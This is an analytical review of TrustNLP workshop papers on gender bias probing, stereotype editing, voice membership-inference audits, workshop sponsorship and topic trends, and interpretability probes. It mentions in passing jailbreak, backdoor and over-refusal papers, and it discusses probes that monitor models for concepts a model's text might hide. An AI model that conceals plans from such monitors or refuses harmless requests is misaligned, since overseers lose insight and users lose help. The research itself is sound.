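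L = n₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | zᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and C is the number of possible labels, here 2. The sum runs over all later labels yᵢ with their hidden states zᵢ.

The score, called compression, is the length without a probe divided by L. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its scores only make sense this way round.) A compression of 1 means that the hidden states don't help. BERT's last layer scores about 23, so the average label takes 1/23 of a bit, which corresponds to a probe assigning the right gender a probability of about 97%.

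The early layers differ from model to model. After these layers, gender information falls, at one point below the level in a copy of the model with random weights, then rises to its highest level in the last layer.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four debiasing methods. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on text with the gendered words changed, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Of the other two, one adds small trained modules and the other subtracts the part of the hidden states associated with gender. The table compares compression in the last layer with three tests of outputs. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on StereoSet and DiFair.

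| Model | Compression | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original | 23.47 | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
| Dropout added afterwards | 24.63 | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |
| BERT-large, original | 23.08 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Augmentation added afterwards | 20.34 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |
| Augmentation from the start | 11.98 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |

With dropout, BERT-base improved on all three output tests, but its last layer encoded slightly more gender information. In BERT-large, augmentation gave nearly the same DiFair score whether applied during the original training or afterwards, but compression fell by 48% in one case and 12% in the other.

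Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that developers should build fairness into the original training. Their best result is less impressive than it looks, because at a compression of 11.98 the probe still gives the correct gender a probability of about 94%. Using the hidden states saves 92% of the bits needed to send the gender labels, down from 96% in the original model.

Further training the encoders to predict people's occupations sharply reduced their gender information, often to below the level in a random model trained on the same task. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in such systems may come from the classifier on top of the encoder. This is still a guess, because the experiment didn't measure whether the predictions treated men and women alike.

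The paper's definition of bias is also very broad. A model counts as biased if gender is much easier to read from it than from a random model, yet any model needs some information about gender to work out whom "she" refers to. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. There is some evidence that the measure matters in practice. An earlier study by Orgad and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that compression tracked bias in practical tasks better than other internal measures did. The paper's stated limits are that it covers only gender, English biographies and encoders, so it doesn't show what happens inside a chatbot.

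Gupta and colleagues name mismatches between internal and output bias as one of the newer themes in the workshop's fairness research.

### Editing stereotypes out of a model

*BiasEdit*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), works with models that are closer to chatbots. It uses model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters to alter one behavior while leaving the rest intact. Its sentences come in groups of three, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined" instead of "soft", and a nonsense version with "fish". An unbiased model should give the first two equal probability, and the edit should leave the probability of the nonsense version unchanged.

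Small editor networks make the changes. For each layer, an editor receives the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the difference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. From this it calculates a change to the weights. Training adjusts the editors to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = KL(P′(s) ‖ P′(a)) + KL(P′(a) ‖ P′(s)) + λ KL(P(m) ‖ P′(m))

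P and P′ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and s, a and m are the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless sentences. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The first two terms reduce stereotyping, the last protects language ability, and λ sets the balance. Without the last term, GPT-2 Medium's language score fell by 52 to 62 points instead of 2 to 9.

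The main tests used sentences from StereoSet. The table's stereotype scores are the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence, before and after editing. A score of 50 is ideal because it means the model showed no preference either way. The last column gives the percentage-point change in how often the model preferred a meaningful sentence to nonsense, for the gender, race and religion edits in that order.

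| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | −8.8, −5.1, −1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | −4.8, −4.4, −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | −8.8, −8.6, 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | −13.4, −11.8, −10.0 |

Older debiasing methods mostly left the scores further from 50. One of them, Self-Debias, did slightly better than BiasEdit on race in Mistral, but it lowered the model's language ability score by 29 points.

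Llama 3's results are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' claim that BiasEdit has "little to no impact" on language ability. The model ranked nonsense above a meaningful sentence in about 4% of comparisons before the gender edit and about 18% afterwards. The damage was smaller on three general tests of reading, knowledge and common sense. Llama 3's score dropped from 70.0% to 65.2% on one of them, and every other fall was below two points.

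The scores also come from favorable conditions. The editors receive the test sentences in batches and calculate a new edit for each batch, and the scores are averages over the edited models. The results show that the editors can correct stereotypes they are given, which is easier than producing one model that behaves well on unseen text. Xu and colleagues also report results for the best of several layer choices.

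A test with synonyms gave mixed results. Scores moved closer to 50 in 8 of 12 combinations of model and bias type, but Mistral's gender score went from 48.2 to 58.2, farther from 50 than with no edit. (The figure 58.17 appears three times in that table, so there may be a copying error.) Synonyms alone moved the unedited Llama 3's gender score from 72.3 to 45.4. A score that depends so much on exact wording is an unreliable measure of what a model has learned about men and women. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single sentences, not the longer answers people get from a chatbot.

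### Output scores and internal bias

Xu and colleagues criticize earlier methods because they correct a model's output but leave the model itself biased. BiasEdit changes the model, but its stereotype score compares the probabilities of sentences, which are outputs. The dropout result in BERT-base shows that outputs can improve while internal gender information increases, so a good score after an edit is not enough to show that the internal bias is gone.

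A model's layers run in order, so changing the last two of Llama 3's 32 blocks cannot affect what the first 30 compute for a given text. Any stereotyped associations in those 30 blocks remain. The edited blocks may remove the associations from the earlier blocks' output, or may only keep them from affecting the choice of words. The second happened to facts in Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuned LLaMA 2, where the later layers suppressed knowledge that the model still had.

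Running Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probe on an edited model wouldn't show whether the edit had removed the stereotype, because even an unbiased model should encode that "she" refers to a woman. A better test would be to train a probe on sentences that state a person's gender and apply it to sentences that don't, such as "The nurse went home". If the probe predicted "woman" for those sentences as often after the edit as before, the stereotype would still be in the model.

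Broad tests of outputs may be enough for a chatbot whose users see only its text. Internal bias matters more when a developer builds a search engine on the model's hidden states or trains the model further, because suppressed associations could then affect results again.

### Auditing a model for a speaker's data

Training can also leave traces of individual people in a model. Membership inference tests whether someone's data was in the training set. An attacker can use it to find out something private, but it can also serve as a privacy audit, for example when someone suspects that a company trained a model on their voice without permission. It doesn't cover the leaks that happen while a model is in use, which Mireshghallah studies.

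In *Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed an audit for models that match sound with text. These models turn each recording and each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. Here, each pair is a recording of a speaker and a text about that person. The audit tests whether the training set contained any recording with a given description.

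Earlier audits send the person's voice to the model, which gives the company the voice if it didn't already have it. Sending a description with it also reveals whose voice it is. A voice can identify someone and is hard to change. Cheng and colleagues' method sends only the description, so the person gives away less, though the description can still contain details such as age and region.

The method starts with random audio and adjusts it until its embedding is as close as possible to that of the description. It does this 100 times from different starting points and calculates two numbers:

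S = (1/n) Σ cos(t, xᵢ)

D = √((1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

Here t is the embedding of the description, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th finished audio clip, x̄ is the average of those clip embeddings, and n is 100. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so S measures how well the finished audio matches the text, and D measures how much the results vary. Both tend to differ between descriptions that were in the training set and those that were not.

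To find out what S and D look like for unfamiliar text, the auditor generates 100 strings of gibberish, which almost certainly were not in the training data. Four anomaly detectors learn the normal range of S and D from these strings, then vote on whether the real description is abnormal. If enough of them vote that it is, the auditor concludes that the person's data was in the training set.

Cheng and colleagues trained their own models on two collections of speech, LibriSpeech and Common Voice. They took 3,000 speakers from Common Voice, put half in the training set, and had GPT-4o write a description of each speaker from details such as age, gender and region. The audit was right 91–93% of the time on LibriSpeech and 82% on Common Voice. The best earlier method, which needs the person's voice, reached 88% on LibriSpeech and 74–76% on Common Voice. Comparing the finished audio with a real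 recording, which the auditor is supposed to keep away from the model, raised accuracy by another 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points.

An accuracy of 82% is too low for a single result to count as proof. The Common Voice figures imply that roughly a quarter of people who weren't in the training set would get a false positive. Zheng, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Tracing Training Footprints*, point out that in practice most samples were not in the training data. If only 1% of people who requested an audit were in the training set, about 96% of positive results would be wrong.

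The paper has no limitations section, although the organizers asked for one in the call for papers. The audit is seriously limited because it looks for an exact description from the training set, and an outsider would rarely know how a company had worded it. It may also need more access than an outsider has. Cheng and colleagues assume that the auditor sees only embeddings and matching scores, which Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) call "black-box" access in a preprint of the same title. But the audit adjusts the audio by gradient descent, which normally requires running calculations backwards through the model. That is easy with a downloaded model but usually impossible through a company's website. A company could also detect the gibberish and return misleading answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest using invented people instead, such as an "Alien Biologist" from Mars, but give no accuracy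 for this version.

Later work on models that match images with text casts doubt on many results of this kind. Gomez's *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* found that most tests take members from one data collection and non-members from another, so a detector can score well by telling the collections apart, without finding any trace of training. When both groups came from the same web crawl, earlier attacks performed close to chance. Cheng and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem on Common Voice, where both groups come from the same collection, but they don't explain how they chose the non-members for LibriSpeech, where accuracy was higher. Their Common Voice models also learned from only 1,500 speakers, and a model trained on millions would probably retain much less about each one.

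Other work suggests the approach can extend beyond speech. Li, Cheng and Jia (2025) presented *TUNI*, a similar text-only audit for image-text models, at the privacy workshop in Albuquerque. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) judged sets of samples together instead of one at a time. With five samples per set, it reached an AUROC above 0.8 on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Someone with several photos or recordings online might therefore get a more reliable answer by testing them as a group.

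## How the 2025 edition compares with those before and after it

The workshop's organizers classify only one 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues' speech audit, as privacy research, compared with six from 2023. These figures come from Gupta and colleagues' review of all 144 archival papers from the first six editions. The review is the fullest record of how the workshop has changed, but it is an insider account, since twelve of its thirteen authors have edited at least one volume of the proceedings.

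### Organizers and sponsors

Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Jwala Dhamala of Amazon have helped run every edition. Seven of the nine 2024 editors stayed for 2025, while Anaelia Ovalle and Jieyu Zhao left. Anubrata Das, Tharindu Kumarage and Yixin Wan joined, and Satyapriya Krishna and Anil Ramakrishna, who had edited the first volume in 2021, returned. Krishna and Wan had reviewed papers for the 2024 edition, according to the front matter of *The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024).

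All twelve appear again in the next call for papers, TrustNLP's *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*. The only addition is Christos Christodoulopoulos of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator.

Several of the twelve had changed employers by then. Ninareh Mehrabi and Ramakrishna had moved from Amazon to Meta, and Anoop Kumar from Amazon to Capital One. Yang Trista Cao, who was at the University of Maryland in 2024 and the University of Texas in 2025, had moved to Amazon, as had Krishna, who was at Harvard in 2024.

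Amazon was the only sponsor in 2024. Capital One joined in 2025 and Meta in 2026, and the organizers said they would spend the money on diversity, participation and mentoring. By 2026, ten of the thirteen organizers had ties to a sponsor, seven of them to Amazon. The 2025 proceedings show six organizers with ties to Amazon, but the number was probably seven, because they give no affiliation for Rahul Gupta, who was at Amazon in 2024 and 2026. Amazon and Meta both build language models, so companies whose products are under study partly fund the workshop and employ most of the people who run it.

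### Topics in the calls

In 2024 the organizers complained that researchers worked on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency separately and missed the conflicts between them. They gave the example of fairness checks, which may require sensitive data about a system's users and so put privacy at risk. Most of the eleven topics in the 2025 call and the thirteen in the 2026 call covered these concerns separately.

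The 2026 list of topics added unlearning (making a model forget particular training data), model editing, causal inference, and dual use (research that can serve harmful ends as well as good ones). It dropped alignment, multimodal models, methods for finding out what people prefer, and participatory NLP, in which the people a system affects help design it. The privacy topic narrowed from protecting data and preventing leaks to "Privacy-Preserving Model Training", which leaves out the leaks during use that Mireshghallah studies.

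These lists are a weak guide to what the workshop accepts, since both are explicitly non-exhaustive. *BiasEdit* was a model-editing paper a year before model editing was added to the list. The 2026 edition accepted *Hair-Trigger Alignment* after alignment had been dropped from the list. The introduction to the 2026 call covers agents that write code and browse the web at some length, but they appear in none of the thirteen topics.

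The minimum review score for the fast track rose from 2.5 to 2.75, and the time between the direct-submission deadline and the decisions grew from about three weeks to nearly eight. The sixth edition was set for 4 July 2026 in San Diego, alongside ACL's main annual conference.

### Papers by year and theme

The table gives Gupta and colleagues' final counts. A paper can have several themes or none.

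| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Archival papers** | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ACL Anthology's page for the series, *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)*, shows one more paper for each of the first five years, probably because its totals include each volume's front matter.

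The organizers accepted 40 papers in 2024 and 45 in 2025. The proceedings grew much more, from 21 papers to 38, mainly because they included about half of the accepted papers in 2024 and more than four fifths in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 volume would have had about 24 papers. Selection also became stricter in 2025. The year before, the organizers had rejected only four of 44 submissions.

The review covers only archival papers, so it leaves out the 19 that the workshop accepted in 2024 but didn't print, nearly half of the total. The review counts no privacy papers for that year, although the introduction to the 2024 proceedings mentions privacy among the papers' subjects. The privacy papers may have been among those 19.

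Privacy papers could also go to the specialist workshop in Albuquerque, whose papers appear in Habernal, Ghanavati and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2025). RC Trust's *where language models meet their blind spots* reports that the workshop's seventh edition took place at ACL 2026. One privacy paper a year at TrustNLP is therefore poor evidence of how much researchers care about privacy.

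Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable theme. The number of fairness papers has hardly changed since 2023, but the volumes have grown, so their share fell from 29% in 2024 to 15% in 2026.

### One author and two language models

One of the review's authors read every paper's title and abstract and marked each theme that was a main focus. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, labeled the papers using the same definitions. The three sets of labels matched exactly for 87 of the 144 papers. The author then reviewed the other 57 alongside the models' answers and chose the final labels.

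To measure agreement before that second look, Gupta and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labelers each give a label to 10% of papers. They would agree on 82% of papers by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so if they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.56.

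The correction matters here because most papers don't have most labels. Sonnet matched the author on 92.2% of the 864 yes-or-no decisions, six for each of 144 papers. Only 153 of the final answers are "yes", so answering "no" every time would match the final labels on 82%.

Kappa over all themes was 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.72 for Nova. Sonnet's labels matched the author's closely on fairness (0.89) and privacy (0.88), less on truthfulness (0.65), and least on ethics and safety (0.53). The review had no second human labeler, so it doesn't measure how closely two organizers would agree.

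### Three trends under other labels

According to the review's abstract, truthfulness made up 37% of papers "by 2025-2026", but that is the figure for 2025 alone (14 of 38 papers). The share was 32% in 2026 and 34% across the two years combined. Growth since 2022 is large whichever figure is used, but the share peaked in 2025.

Explainability is the review's most striking trend, with nine papers in the first two years, two in 2025 and thirteen in 2026 (though the review's text gives eleven for 2026, unlike its table). The 2025 low depends partly on one person's judgment. Sonnet gave the label to four papers that year, adding two on bias. One looks for bias in a model's attention heads, and the other is Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's gender study. The labeling instructions define explainability to include "probing of internal representations", which is a good reason to give the second paper the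 label. Nova also found four explainability papers, but only two were the same as Sonnet's.

Sonnet's labels for 2026 include at least nine explainability papers, up from four. That is still a revival, but a much smaller one than a rise from two to thirteen.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the revival to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. That explanation fits about half of the thirteen papers well. Others are closer to the workshop's older interests. They include a dataset of Korean legal questions with explanations, a study of words that indicate fake reviews, and a comparison of models' explanations with human ones.

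The safety counts are the least reliable. The author counted three papers in 2025 and nine in 2026, while Sonnet found at least six and at least nine, so the number may have risen by about half rather than tripled. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from papers on jailbreaks and red teaming, which the instructions put under robustness. Sonnet often added safety as a second label, as it did for Kim and Cho's jailbreak defense, but the author usually didn't. The review is also inconsistent, because it discusses *Hair-Trigger Alignment* and a paper on models that refuse harmless requests under safety in 2026, but its final labels put both under robustness only.

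### Do topics follow capabilities?

The review's main historical claim is that the workshop's topics follow new AI capabilities. Papers on robustness, truthfulness and privacy multiplied in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Better models in 2023 and 2024 led to work on trade-offs between goals. Agents and multimodal systems then led to work on safety and model internals.

The workshop's mix of topics changed after 2022. None of the first 16 papers was about truthfulness, compared with 30% of papers from 2023 on. If the topic had been equally common before 2023, the chance of finding none among those 16 would have been about 0.4%. The same calculation for robustness gives about 2%.

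The cause is less clear. Many of the new papers in 2023 had little to do with chatbots. One was about defending BERT, a model from 2018, against backdoors, another was about attacking models of Tibetan script, and two were about rewording text to hide private information. The number of privacy papers then fell from six to none in 2024, while chatbots kept improving. The venue may also have attracted a wider range of authors in 2023, because the workshop took place with ACL in Toronto, and ACL is by far the most popular conference for workshops.

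Gupta and colleagues chose the events and matched them to the papers afterwards. With a major AI release every few months, almost any change of topic will come soon after one. They acknowledge that they found the pattern in hindsight and can't say whether it will hold, though their conclusion says the changes happen "in lockstep" with how people use AI. A fairer test would be to name a new capability now, predict which theme will grow, and count the papers at the next two editions.

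The review by Gupta and colleagues also compares TrustNLP with the ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP conferences from 2021 to 2026. They selected the 2,169 main-conference papers with at least one of 30 trust-related keywords in the title and had Sonnet label them. They used Sonnet's labels for the TrustNLP papers too, so that the same model labelled both sets. They report that the workshop's mix of themes is close to the average of the four conferences.

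But the TrustNLP papers didn't have to pass the keyword filter. Li and colleagues' *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, for example, has none of the 14 keywords the review names, so a similar paper at a main conference might never have reached Sonnet. The choice of keywords partly determines the resulting mix of themes. The published chart also pools all six years, so it can't show whether the conferences changed direction when the workshop did.

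### The return of interpretability in 2026

Some of the 2026 papers use probes, as KEEN and the gender study did, and one is a warning about the method. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-14B, 750 questions, each meant to require one of three types of reasoning: deduction (logic problems), induction (science questions) or abduction (choosing the best explanation of two observations). A probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the type correctly every time.

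However, each type came from a different dataset, so the probe may have been detecting the dataset rather than the type. When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the hidden states that a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The paper concludes that format explains the whole result, which is more than the experiment can show. Each reasoning type comes from its own dataset, so subtracting the differences between datasets also subtracts the differences between reasoning types. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent the three types separately. The experiment does establish that the perfect score was not evidence of separate types. Testing what the model represents would require questions that present each reasoning type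 in several formats.

Their other test avoids this problem. While the model was answering, they pushed its hidden states from one reasoning type toward another, then repeated this with equally large pushes in 20 random directions. About five of the random pushes did at least as well as the targeted one on their measure of accuracy (p = 0.286), so the direction that neatly separated the types had no clear effect on the model's reasoning.

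Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built their training data to prevent this kind of shortcut. They wanted probes that take little compute and could monitor a model for chosen concepts, starting with ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two texts from each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The sentences have nearly the same structure, so a probe can't rely on format to tell them apart.

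The probes worked well on most layers of the models, and the researchers could shrink them to fewer than 80 parameters without losing much accuracy. The researchers also ran the probes word by word through short stories in which the concept appeared only in two linking sentences. In their example from Llama 3 8B, the ambition score rises as a character's ambition becomes clear and falls when the story moves on.

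Abdelwahab and colleagues argue for looking inside a model partly because its words may be misleading. Their tests don't cover misleading text, because the labels come from the text itself. A probe that detects ambition in a story about ambition may still miss a plan that never appears in the model's output.

Researchers can also change hidden states to control what a model does. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, made models answer in a different language from the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that turn a hidden state into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. For each of 21 languages, they averaged the features over text in that language and subtracted the average for the other languages. Adding the resulting vector while the model generates text pushes its output toward that language.

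The difficulty is choosing the layer, which researchers usually do by trial and error. Al Ghussin and colleagues calculated how strongly the language vectors at each layer correlate with one another, and from the table of correlations computed

f = λ₁ / Σ λₖ

where the λₖ are the table's eigenvalues and λ₁ is the largest. If all the vectors point the same way, f is 1, and the layer hardly distinguishes between languages. If f is low, the languages have little in common there, and the quality of the output suffers. The rule is to steer where f is about 0.5. It picked layers 14 and 23 of Gemma 2 9B and layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and these gave the best overall balance between using the right language and writing well.

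The rule also helped explain why steering with an existing set of Llama autoencoders did almost nothing. They were trained mostly on English, and no layer reached the balance point. For Gemma, autoencoders trained on all 21 languages beat English-only ones on every measure, while the gains for Llama were smaller. All the scores came from automatic measures, and Al Ghussin and colleagues say people still need to check the translations and the method needs stronger comparisons with other ways of steering.
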